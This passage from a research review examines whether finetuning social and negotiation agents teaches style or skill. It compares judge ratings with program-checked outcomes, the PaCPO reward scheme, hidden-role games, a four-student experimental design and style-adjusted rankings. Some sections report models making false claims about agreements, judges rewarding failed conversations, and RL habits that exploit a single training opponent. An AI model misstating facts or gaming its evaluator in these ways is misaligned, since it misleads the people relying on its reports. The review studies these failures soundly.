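The published figures imply that 39.6% of all conversations failed, so the failure rate among highly rated conversations was less than 4 percentage points lower. A low rating was more informative, since 225 of the 314 conversations that received one failed (72%), but the judge gave low ratings to only one conversation in ten.

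GPT-5.6 Luna had a slightly higher average goal rating than Gemini 3.7 Flash (9.61 against 9.54) but a much lower verified success rate (52.1% against 82.5%). On the program's feasibility check alone, Luna trailed by only 13 points (73.8% against 87.1%), so much of the 30-point gap in verified success depends on the integrity judge.

Goal ratings ranked the models reasonably well, with a rank correlation of 0.78 between average rating and verified success. They are less useful for showing how much better one model is than another, because twelve of the thirteen models averaged between 9.12 and 9.75 while their verified success ranged from 50% to 83%.

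People can miss failures too. In *GAUGE*, Bodhwani, Tran and Wei (2026) found that 57.5% of the customer-service conversations people rated as satisfying had failed the customer's task, about the same as the 57.3% failure rate in the whole sample.

### Finetuning on a teacher's conversations

To see what imitation adds, HICO-Bench finetuned Qwen3-8B on 209 conversations by a teacher, split into 991 training examples. It also used PaCPO, its own reinforcement learning method, to train both the original model and the finetuned one.

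| Qwen3-8B | Feasible | Integrity | Verified success | Goal rating | Believability | Understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 49.6% | 25.8% | 20.4% | 7.47 | 6.31 | 7.56 |
| SFT | 46.3% | 29.6% | 25.8% | 7.35 | 6.62 | 7.10 |
| PaCPO | 52.9% | 35.4% | 28.3% | 7.83 | 6.70 | 7.95 |
| SFT, then PaCPO | 48.8% | 36.3% | 31.7% | 7.29 | 7.03 | 7.47 |

The last three columns are a judge's ratings out of 10. "Understanding" measures how accurately the student interpreted the information it already had and what it was told, including whether it separated facts from assumptions.

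SFT raised verified success by 5.4 points, entirely because the student's conversations matched its plans better. The untrained model reached 119 feasible plans in 240 tasks, and the conversation supported 49 of them (41%). The SFT student reached only 111, but the conversation supported 62 of them (56%).

One reading is that the student learned style. Repeating oneself and leaking formatting text both count against integrity, and a student can learn to avoid them without learning to find a plan that suits both sides. The ratings fit this reading, because believability rose while understanding fell. The ratings for handling missing information and for responding appropriately to what the student knew also fell slightly.

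The other reading is that integrity is part of coordinating well. Someone who claims authority they don't have, or writes down something other than what they agreed, has failed at the task even if the form is right. In one HICO-Bench conversation, the untrained model plays Finley, who has to share a table with Harper. It says their time slots overlap when they don't, and Harper accepts the mistake. After PaCPO, the model points out the four-minute gap between the slots. Both conversations end with the same feasible plan, so the improvement shows up only in the integrity check.

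The integrity score is a single pass or fail, so it doesn't show how much of SFT's gain came from tidier conversation and how much from fewer false statements. The drop in understanding is evidence against the more generous reading, that the model made fewer false statements, but the researchers treat the understanding rating as exploratory, and another model assigned it.

The results are also too uncertain to settle the matter. If we treat the tasks as independent, the standard error of the difference in verified success is

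$$\sqrt{\frac{0.204 \times 0.796 + 0.258 \times 0.742}{240}} \approx 0.038,$$

or nearly 4 points. The 95% interval for the gain therefore runs from about −2 to 13 points. The drop in feasibility, 3.3 points with a standard error of 4.6, could also be chance.

The tasks aren't independent, because each scenario supplies four of them. This makes the true error larger, but both models faced the same tasks, which could make it smaller. The calculation also leaves out differences between training runs, because the researchers trained each student only once.

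Integrity scores also depend on the judge. The researchers gave 240 conversations to a second model, Kimi-K3, which agreed with the main judge, Qwen3.8-Max, in 90% of cases but passed 40% of the conversations, while Qwen3.8-Max passed 30%. Two human experts who reviewed 48 conversations agreed with the program on feasibility every time and with Qwen3.8-Max on integrity 82% of the time. None of these checks included the SFT student, so they could have missed a bias in the judge towards the way the student's teacher talks.

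### Rewarding the turn that changes the plan

PaCPO, short for Paired-Credit Policy Optimization, uses the two versions of a scenario to work out which turns helped. The reward for a whole conversation is

$$R = 0.8F + 0.2I,$$

where $F$ and $I$ are 1 if the conversation passes the feasibility and integrity checks and 0 if it doesn't. To divide this reward among the turns, the researchers run the student in both versions. After each turn, they ask it, outside the conversation, which plan it would write down if the conversation stopped there. The program then checks both plans in both versions. Let $M_{ij}$ be 1 if the plan from version $j$ works in version $i$, and 0 otherwise.

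Suppose the student plays Leo and Maya can attend in version 0 but not in version 1. Before she tells him, he plans to take over in both. Once he knows, he plans to review her slide in version 0 and to present in version 1. The results of the checks change from

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \quad\text{to}\quad M = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The paired credit for version $i$ is

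$$d_i = M_{ii} - M_{i,1-i}.$$

The credit is 0 while Leo has the same plan in both versions and 1 once his plan in each version fits only that version. The method counts this credit only after the deciding fact is available to the student in both conversations. If the fact is on the partner's card, another model marks the turn at which the partner discloses it.

After each turn $t$, the method calculates

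$$\Phi_{i,t} = 0.25\,M_{ii} + 0.10\,d_i,$$

and the reward for the turn is the change in $\Phi$. The last turn gets whatever remains of $R$. If $\Phi$ rises from 0 to 0.25 and then 0.35 in a fully successful conversation, the three rewards are 0.25, 0.10 and 0.65. They add up to 1, so the method changes when the student receives the reward but not how much it receives in total.

A lucky guess can still earn early credit. In the example, Leo gets 0.25 in version 1 before he knows anything, because his plan to take over happens to be right there. Only the 0.10 depends on comparing the two versions.

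PaCPO raised verified success from 20.4% to 28.3%, a gain of about two standard errors. Two standard reinforcement learning methods, PPO and GRPO, reached 25.0% and 26.3% with the same final reward. PaCPO scored 26.3% both when the researchers replaced the other version's plan with a second plan from the same version and when they shuffled the credit among the turns. Full PaCPO's lead over each of these alternatives is smaller than one standard error, so there is better evidence for training on checked outcomes than for the pairing itself.

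SFT followed by PaCPO gave the highest verified success, 31.7%. That is 11.3 points above the untrained model, with a standard error of about 4, and is the clearest gain. This student reached slightly fewer feasible plans than the untrained model and had the lowest goal rating in the table. Its verified success was higher because the conversation supported 65% of its feasible plans.

The feasibility figures are also weak evidence of whether these small students adjust their plans to the facts. A model that passes a share $f$ of the tasks must pass both versions in at least a share $2f - 1$ of the pairs. That minimum is 74% for Gemini 3.7 Flash but only 6% for the PaCPO student, and the other three students in the table could have reached their averages without passing both versions of any pair.

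The results for individual task types are more informative. When a buyer and seller had to agree on a quantity, PPO and PaCPO both reached 75% feasibility, so each must have handled both versions of at least half of these task pairs. When the speakers had to divide a cost or a resource, PaCPO found feasible plans in 77.5% of tasks, but its verified success was 17.5%, the same as before training.

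The researchers also trained Qwen3-8B on CaSiNo, a negotiation in which two campers divide food, water and firewood. PaCPO raised the agreement rate from 36.0% to 64.0% and a score for mutual benefit from 27.4% to 49.4% of the maximum. Failed talks score zero, so dividing this score by the agreement rate gives the average quality of the deals, which rose only from 76% to 77% of the maximum. Nearly all of the gain in mutual benefit therefore came from reaching more deals.

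HICO-Bench covers only tasks whose outcome can be recorded on a form, so it can't test, for example, whether a student is good at comforting a friend.

### Games with rules that decide the winner

Games also provide checked outcomes. *SocialGym* (He, Zhou and Sap, 2026) introduces 22 games of bargaining, bluffing and finding hidden opponents, and has ten models play one another in every role. The rules decide each result without a judge.

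The games can expose habits that would look harmless or even helpful in conversation. In Chameleon, players give one-word clues to show that they know a secret word, while one player, the Chameleon, doesn't know it and has to hide that. If the other players catch the Chameleon, it can still win by guessing the word. GPT-4o never gave the word as its clue, but it named the word in 96% of its games when explaining its suspicions afterwards. The prompt didn't warn players that the Chameleon reads the discussion, so the models may have misunderstood the game.

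In SocialGym, the player with the better result also had the higher average SOTOPIA rating in 92.5% of comparisons. This looks much better than the HICO-Bench result, but the SocialGym transcripts show who won. Without the goal rating, agreement fell to 81.0%.

In *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) then used the games for training. They finetuned three Qwen3 models on winning turns by GPT-5-mini, GPT-4o and Gemma-3-27B in three hidden-role games, then applied reinforcement learning with winning or losing as the main reward. They tested each trained model against Gemma-3-27B in those games and in three others it hadn't trained on.

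| Student | Practised games: untrained | After SFT | After reinforcement learning | New games: untrained | After SFT | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 29.2% | 48.9% | 80.8% | 19.7% | 32.5% | 36.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 33.3% | 56.7% | 81.1% | 38.6% | 39.7% | 54.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 42.2% | 61.4% | 82.2% | 45.8% | 48.3% | 55.6% |

SFT clearly helped all three students win the games they had practised. In the new games, the gains for the two larger students were small enough to be due to chance, while the smallest student's win rate rose by 12.8 points. The smallest student started from a very low level, so it may have learned basics that the larger models already had.

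SFT taught the 4B student more than style. In Chameleon, one of the new games, it gave away the secret word in 28% of its speeches, down from 90%. Across all six games, incoherent speeches fell from 17% to 5%, and its believability rating rose from 5.5 to 6.5. But it won the new games no more often than before, so a judge who looked only at believability would have overestimated its progress in them.

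Reinforcement learning had the opposite effect on the 4B student. Its win rate in the new games rose by 14.7 points over SFT, while its believability fell to 6.0. It voted for hidden opponents more often in both the new and the practised games. It also began to copy what other players said, which sounds strange but helps the team vote together. In one game of Werewolves, a villager accuses two players of pushing for Shirley to become a target. The other three villagers, including Shirley, repeat the accusation word for word, and together they vote out a werewolf.

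Rule-based rewards can also produce habits that work only against the opponent used in training. When the 4B student had to hide its role, reinforcement learning raised its win rate against Gemma, its training opponent, from 51.9% to 74.4%. Its win rate against Qwen3.8-27B, which it had not played in training, stayed at 37.5%. When the student had to find the hidden players, it improved by about the same amount against both opponents.

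The 54.4% figure is also biased upward, because He and colleagues reported the checkpoint that did best in the new games. After 60 more training steps, the score fell to 44.7%. Ten other runs, with half as many games per training step, all finished above SFT, with an average final score of 45.8%, about 6 points higher. These runs are better evidence of a general gain, though the gain is smaller.

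Results were less encouraging in *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (2026), which also trained models on hidden-role games. Rewarding models based only on whether they won didn't reliably teach them to work out each player's role. More specific rewards for reading and influencing other players worked better.

### Other tasks with checked results

Outside these games, imitation has produced both small and large gains. *User-Oriented Multi-Turn Dialogue Generation with Tool Use at scale* (2026) finetuned 4B and 30B Qwen3 models on synthetic conversations between users and agents that query databases. The finetuned models did better on customer-service tasks than models trained on other datasets. The researchers attribute this partly to the real database results in the training conversations, which suggests that the content of the conversations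 mattered as well as their style.

The way developers select conversations can also limit what a student learns. In *Bridging Blind Spots With Words* (2026), one model sends messages to help another answer questions about space. Finetuning the sender only on those of its messages that led to a correct answer raised accuracy by a little over 2 points, compared with 6.5 for reinforcement learning. On one group of questions, accuracy rose from 35.1% to 42.4%, but on a harder group it stayed at 25.9%. This filter had removed half of the harder questions from the training data. SOTOPIA-π also kept only highly rated conversations, but it ranked them within each task, which avoids part of this problem.

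Imitation can be essential when the untrained model never tries the right move. In *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*, Hua, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on six negotiation and scheduling tasks, with a reward calculated from the final deal. Their method, SocialRL, is different from the method of the same name tested on SOTOPIA.

On price negotiations based on Craigslist listings, reinforcement learning alone didn't work, because the untrained model, as a buyer, opened below its target price only 3% of the time. GPT-4 sometimes failed to open below its target on SOTOPIA too. After SFT and reinforcement learning, the model opened below its target price 78% of the time, and its average share of the available gain rose from 0.318 to 0.583. SFT on this one task, before any reinforcement learning, raised the average score over all six tasks from 0.389 to 0.460.

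The Craigslist-trained student's score also rose from 0.174 to 0.491 on Marketplace, another task about price, but it did slightly worse at negotiating job contracts and meeting times. We'd expect this if it had learned something useful about haggling but not about negotiation in general. But a fixed habit of opening low could produce much the same result, since Marketplace always has a price that both sides can accept and so never requires the buyer to walk away.

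## How to design a comparison that separates style from skill

Researchers usually compare a finetuned student with the same model before finetuning. That comparison can't separate style from skill, because the training data contains both the teacher's manner and its decisions. These decisions are part of the dialogue's content, which means what a speaker does in the conversation, such as the offers it makes, the facts it reveals and the plans it accepts. An experimenter can separate style from skill by training four students from one base model.

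| Student | Training conversations |
|---|---|
| Neither | The base model's own conversations |
| Style only | The base model's own conversations, rewritten in the teacher's style |
| Content only | The teacher's conversations, rewritten in the base model's plain style |
| Both | The teacher's conversations |

All four need the same scenarios, the same number of turns and the same training settings.

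### Making the training sets

The "neither" student is a better baseline than the untrained model because it has gone through the same training. *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026) used a similar control, repeating its training with a content-free placeholder instead of the solution the teacher normally saw. The model hardly changed, so the training procedure alone hadn't produced the gains. The experimenter shouldn't keep only successful conversations for this student, because selection can itself teach something, as SOTOPIA-π's self-reinforcement stage seems to have done.

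A language model can make the style-only set by rewriting the same conversations in the teacher's voice while keeping every offer, fact and commitment. Ibrahim and colleagues made their warm training data by rewriting, and compared 50 random messages with the originals. Even if none of the 50 had changed in meaning, the true error rate could be almost 6%. If 300 messages had no errors, the rate could be at most 1%. Skill usually leaks into the style-only set when the rewriter improves the content, for example by turning a vague demand into a specific offer.

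Two other methods keep the teacher's exact words but break their link to the facts. The first pairs each scenario with the teacher's replies from a different scenario, as Ye and colleagues did to find boilerplate. The second changes the private facts after the dialogue is generated, for example by replacing a buyer's limit of $80 with a random figure so that the buyer's offers no longer follow from the limit.

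Both methods can misstate the value of the teacher's content. They can understate it because good habits, such as opening below the target price, survive the change. Yu and colleagues' students learned procedures even from solutions with wrong answers. The methods can also overstate it, because the student may learn to ignore its own limit and do worse than the baseline. Restyling is therefore the better main method, with changed facts as a second version to compare.

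The content-only set is the hardest to make. In *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (Ishmam and Marino, 2026), GPT-5.5 corrected a 4-billion-parameter student model's failed attempts at tasks on websites. The student completed 33.0% of the tasks after training on corrections in GPT-5.5's own style, and 41.1% when GPT-5.5 imitated examples of the student's writing. It completed only 25.9% when it rewrote GPT-5.5's corrections itself, probably because the rewriting damaged the reasoning. An experimenter who used this last method would have underestimated the value of the content in GPT-5.5's corrections.

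Traces of the teacher's style can also survive. In *How to Fine-Tune a Reasoning Model?*, a teacher imitated an example of Qwen3-8B's writing. To human readers, the final answers looked very similar to Qwen's, but training on them still caused severe forgetting. The paper suggests that the long reasoning before each answer may have kept the teacher's style.

A small classifier can be a stricter test than human readers. It should use only features like punctuation, sentence length and common function words, because the teacher's turns also differ from the student's in content. If it can still distinguish the teacher's turns from the student's, some of the teacher's style remains. The experimenter should also run the "neither" and "both" sets through the rewriter, with instructions to keep their current style, so that all four sets contain the rewriter's errors.

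### Measuring style and content separately

In *PersonaFactory*, Doan, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) rewrote the users' messages in existing chatbot conversations to sound like a wide range of invented people. A judge model then gave each rewrite separate scores for whether it had adopted the intended style and whether it still made the same request.

Across the corpus, 67.1% of the rewrites adopted the style, 96.6% kept the request, and 64.9% did both. Under a stricter check for added or missing details as well, about three in four kept the exact request. A bargaining experiment needs the stricter check because a single added detail could be a better offer.

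A comparison needs separate scores for style and content, because a rewriter can do well on style by neglecting content. In a controlled test, Ministral adopted the style about 96% of the time but kept the request only 38% of the time, compared with 77% for Gemma.

Doan and colleagues also compared rewriting a chatbot's reply with generating a new one in the desired style. The rewritten replies had the same content as the original 96.9% of the time, and the newly generated ones 37.6%. Some of that gap is ordinary variation, since in a related pilot two replies generated without style instructions had the same content 59.6% of the time. The rewritten replies adopted the style less often (67.1% against 75.7%), so a style-only set made by rewriting will tend to understate the effect of style.

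### Prompting for the style

A control that takes less compute is to prompt the base model, without finetuning, to talk like the teacher. If the prompted model achieves most of the finetuned student's gain, that gain is weak evidence of a new skill. The prompt should describe only the manner of speaking, unlike the prompt Gong and colleagues used, which also mentioned the speaker's goal.

A prompt that doesn't raise the score is less informative, because it may not have changed the model's style. Ibrahim and colleagues' warmth prompt had weaker effects than finetuning, although accuracy still fell by up to 14 percentage points for Qwen-32B and 12 for Llama-70B when users stated false beliefs. Marquardt and Brule's small model couldn't keep to the required tone at all when given only instructions. The experimenter therefore has to check that the prompt changed the style before interpreting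 an unchanged score.

### An example with invented numbers

Suppose the four students take part in the same negotiations. A judge model decides which ones succeeded, and a program checks whether each deal respects both speakers' private limits. These success rates are invented:

| Student | Judge | Checked outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 20% | 20% |
| Style only | 31% | 21% |
| Content only | 27% | 29% |
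| Both | 40% | 30% |

The effect of style is the average of two differences, one between the students without the teacher's content and one between the students with it. The effect of content works the same way. For the judge's scores,

$$\text{style} = \tfrac12\big[(31-20)+(40-27)\big] = 12, \qquad \text{content} = \tfrac12\big[(27-20)+(40-31)\big] = 8.$$

For the checked outcomes,

$$\text{style} = \tfrac12\big[(21-20)+(30-29)\big] = 1, \qquad \text{content} = \tfrac12\big[(29-20)+(30-21)\big] = 9.$$

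The two effects always add up to the difference between "both" and "neither", which is 20 points for the judge and 10 for the program.

A developer who had trained only the "both" student would have seen the judge's score double. The teacher's content did raise checked success by 9 points, but 12 points of the 20-point gain in the judge's score came from style, which barely improved the deals.

If the style-only student had instead reached 29% on checked outcomes and the content-only student 21%, we would have concluded that the teacher's style itself helped speakers reach workable deals. A leak can also distort the result. If changed facts had taught the style-only student to ignore its limit and its checked score had dropped to 15%, the measured content effect would have been 12 points instead of 9, even though the teacher's content was no more useful.

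Averages can also hide effects that cancel out. Doan and colleagues finetuned an 8-billion-parameter model on four versions of the same 79,817 conversations and tested it on IFEval, a set of instructions that a program can check. These are the average scores over three training runs:

| Users' messages | Original replies | New replies |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 67.9% | 65.1% |
| Restyled | 64.1% | 69.7% |

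Restyling the users' messages lowered the score by 3.8 points with the original replies and raised it by 4.6 points with new ones. These effects average only 0.4 points, so reporting the average alone would make it look as if restyling made no difference. The experimenter should also report the interaction, which is the difference between the two effects. It is 8.4 points here, whereas in the invented example it is 2 for the judge and 0 for the checked outcomes.

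These four versions still don't isolate the effect of the restyled messages. The model that wrote the new replies had access to the invented user's profile, and its replies to restyled messages were much shorter than its replies to the originals (a median of 956 characters against 2,618). Some of the 4.6 points may therefore come from the style of the replies.

### How many conversations to run

To compare two students with success rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, each needs about

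$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

conversations. The 1.96 sets the usual 5% significance level, and the 0.84 gives 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size. For rates of 22.5% and 27.5%, a 5-point difference centred on 25%, the formula gives

$$n = \frac{7.84 \times 0.374}{0.0025} \approx 1{,}200.$$

At these success rates, the 240 tasks per model in *What Makes a Social Agent's Interactions Effective?* are enough to detect a difference with 80% power only if it is about 11 percentage points or larger.

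The average effects in the four-student design are more precise, because each uses all four scores. Detecting a 5-point average effect takes about 600 conversations per student, while detecting a 5-point interaction takes about 2,400. With 1,200 conversations per student, each average effect in the invented example would have a standard error of about 1.25 points. The 9-point effect of content on checked outcomes would be clear, but the 1-point effect of style could easily be zero.

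These figures hold only if conversations are independent. If the experimenter runs each scenario four times and the results within a scenario have a correlation of 0.2, the required number rises by a factor of $1 + 3 \times 0.2 = 1.6$, to about 1,900. New scenarios therefore add more precision than repeats of old ones. Using the same scenarios for all four students recovers some of the lost precision.

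Using more conversations doesn't reduce the variation between training runs. On IFEval, Doan and colleagues' model trained on restyled messages and new replies beat the one trained on restyled messages and original replies by 7.2, 6.5 and 3.3 points in three runs. With only one run, the estimated difference could have been 3.3 points or more than twice that. Three runs for each of the four training sets, or twelve students in all, is a sensible minimum.

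### Partners, judges and output limits

A student may succeed through a habit that happens to suit its training partner. To rule this out, the experimenter needs to test it with partners it hasn't met. These should include some that are often wrong, to expose a habit of yielding, and some that never change their position, even when they are wrong, to expose a habit of insisting.

Changing the partner can also change the result of a comparison between training methods. In *What Makes a Social Agent's Interactions Effective?*, PaCPO led PPO by 3.3 points in verified success when the partner was an untrained Qwen3-8B, but by only 1.1 points when each student talked to a copy of itself.

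A student can also score higher because it has learned the preferences of the judge that selected its training data. The final judge should therefore be a model that didn't write, filter or score that data, preferably one from a different family. PaCPO used Qwen3.8-27B as the judge in training and Qwen3.8-Max in testing. These are separate models, but they come from the same family and may share preferences.

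Using more than one outside judge also helps, because the result can depend on the judge. When Doan and colleagues compared replies from two of their student models, adjusting for length, one judge preferred the first model 46.5% of the time and the other preferred it 53.8% of the time.

All students also need the same limits on words and turns, set high enough that answers almost never reach them. Otherwise a student can appear more skilled just because it finishes sooner, as in Sadasivan's first coding test. Reporting how many answers hit a limit lets readers check whether the limits were high enough.

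### Adjusting for length and tone

When retraining isn't possible, researchers can estimate the effect of style statistically. The usual method starts from the Bradley–Terry model, which turns many pairwise comparisons into a strength $\beta$ for each model, and adds terms for differences in style:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\Big(\beta_A - \beta_B + \sum_f \gamma_f z_f\Big).$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $z_f$ is the difference between the two answers in a feature $f$ such as length, and $\gamma_f$ measures how strongly that feature is associated with winning. The adjusted strengths $\beta$ estimate how the models would compare if their answers had the same measured style.

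The method became widely known through Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by people's votes between two anonymous answers. In August 2024, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, adjusted the ranking for length, headings, bold text and lists. Length had the largest effect. After the adjustment, GPT-4o-mini dropped below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose.

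The difference in length was measured as a share of the two answers' combined length. A gap of 20 tokens is therefore 0.02 for answers of 500 and 520 tokens, but 0.33 for answers of 20 and 40.

*From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024) applied the same kind of regression to an automatic benchmark. Chen, Chiang and colleagues later added variables for emojis and emotional tone in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*. The site, now called Arena, has shown the style-adjusted ranking by default since May 2025, according to *RSI Arena* (2026). Compar:IA, the French government's equivalent, also adjusts for style by default.

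The main risk is that adjusting for style also removes real differences in skill. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang give the example of step-by-step reasoning, which can make an answer both longer and better. Arena similarly warns that answers with a positive tone may also tend to be better.

Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, tested whether adjustment brings a ranking closer to ability. On Compar:IA's live site, adjustment moved GPT-5.3 from 47th to 1st and Mistral Medium from 2nd to 28th, an order many people would find more plausible. They then used about 127,000 votes to compare rankings with an index of models' results on capability tests. For the 38 models with index scores, the rank correlation fell from 0.717 without adjustment to 0.703 after adjusting for formatting, and to 0.635 after also adjusting for length and language.

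The drop from 0.717 to 0.703 is well within the margin of error, so it doesn't show that adjusting for formatting made the ranking worse, but nothing here suggests that the adjustment made it a better measure of ability either. Zilinskas and colleagues conclude that settling the question requires an experiment that varies presentation while keeping content fixed, as the style-only set tries to do.

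The same regression can estimate the four students' success rates adjusted for conversation length, but these estimates can be misleading too. Suppose the content-only student asks about the budget when nobody has mentioned it, and closes more deals as a result. The question also makes its conversations longer, so the regression may attribute part of the gain to length. Researchers should therefore report the results with and without the adjustment.

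Adjusting for length is most trustworthy when lengths differ only slightly. In Ibrahim and colleagues' study, warm models wrote 143 fewer characters per answer, and each 100 extra characters was associated with an error rate 0.32 percentage points lower. Length could therefore explain about 0.46 points of the 7.43-point rise in errors, close to the 0.44 points that the adjustment removed.

Large differences force the regression to extrapolate. In a separate experiment, Doan and colleagues found that a judge preferred one Llama student over another in 57.0% of comparisons, but adjusting for length lowered this to 48.8%. The preferred student's replies were less than half as long, so few pairs were similar enough in length to support the adjusted figure.

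Estimates from one dataset also may not apply to another. For answer length, *RSI Arena* found coefficients of 0.169 and 0.394 in two stages of voting, though their intervals overlap. Zilinskas and colleagues found that a one-standard-deviation difference in bold text went with 30.1% higher odds of winning after a single exchange, but only 7.4% higher odds in longer conversations. This is a reason not to apply estimates from single answers to long negotiations, though it doesn't prove that people care less about formatting as they talk, because users chose whether to continue.

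### When a behaviour is both style and skill

The experimenter has to decide what counts as style before rewriting any dialogues, and the results can't show whether that decision was right. For example, any benefit from clarifying questions counts toward the content effect if the rewriter treats them as content, but toward the style effect if the rewriter adds them to make a speaker sound attentive.

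It helps to run both versions and report how much the result changes. Varying the questions separately is more informative, but it doubles the number of training sets to eight. Paired scenarios can then show whether the student asks only when it lacks a fact and whether it uses the answer. This would establish whether the student asks skilfully, even though asking also makes it sound attentive.

Sometimes no rewrite can separate style from skill. "I could probably go to $70" sounds more tentative than "I'll pay $70", but it also commits the speaker to less, so a rewrite can't remove the hedge without changing the offer. When someone comforts a friend, warmth may be much of the help, so an experimenter can't expect to remove the warmth and leave the help unchanged.
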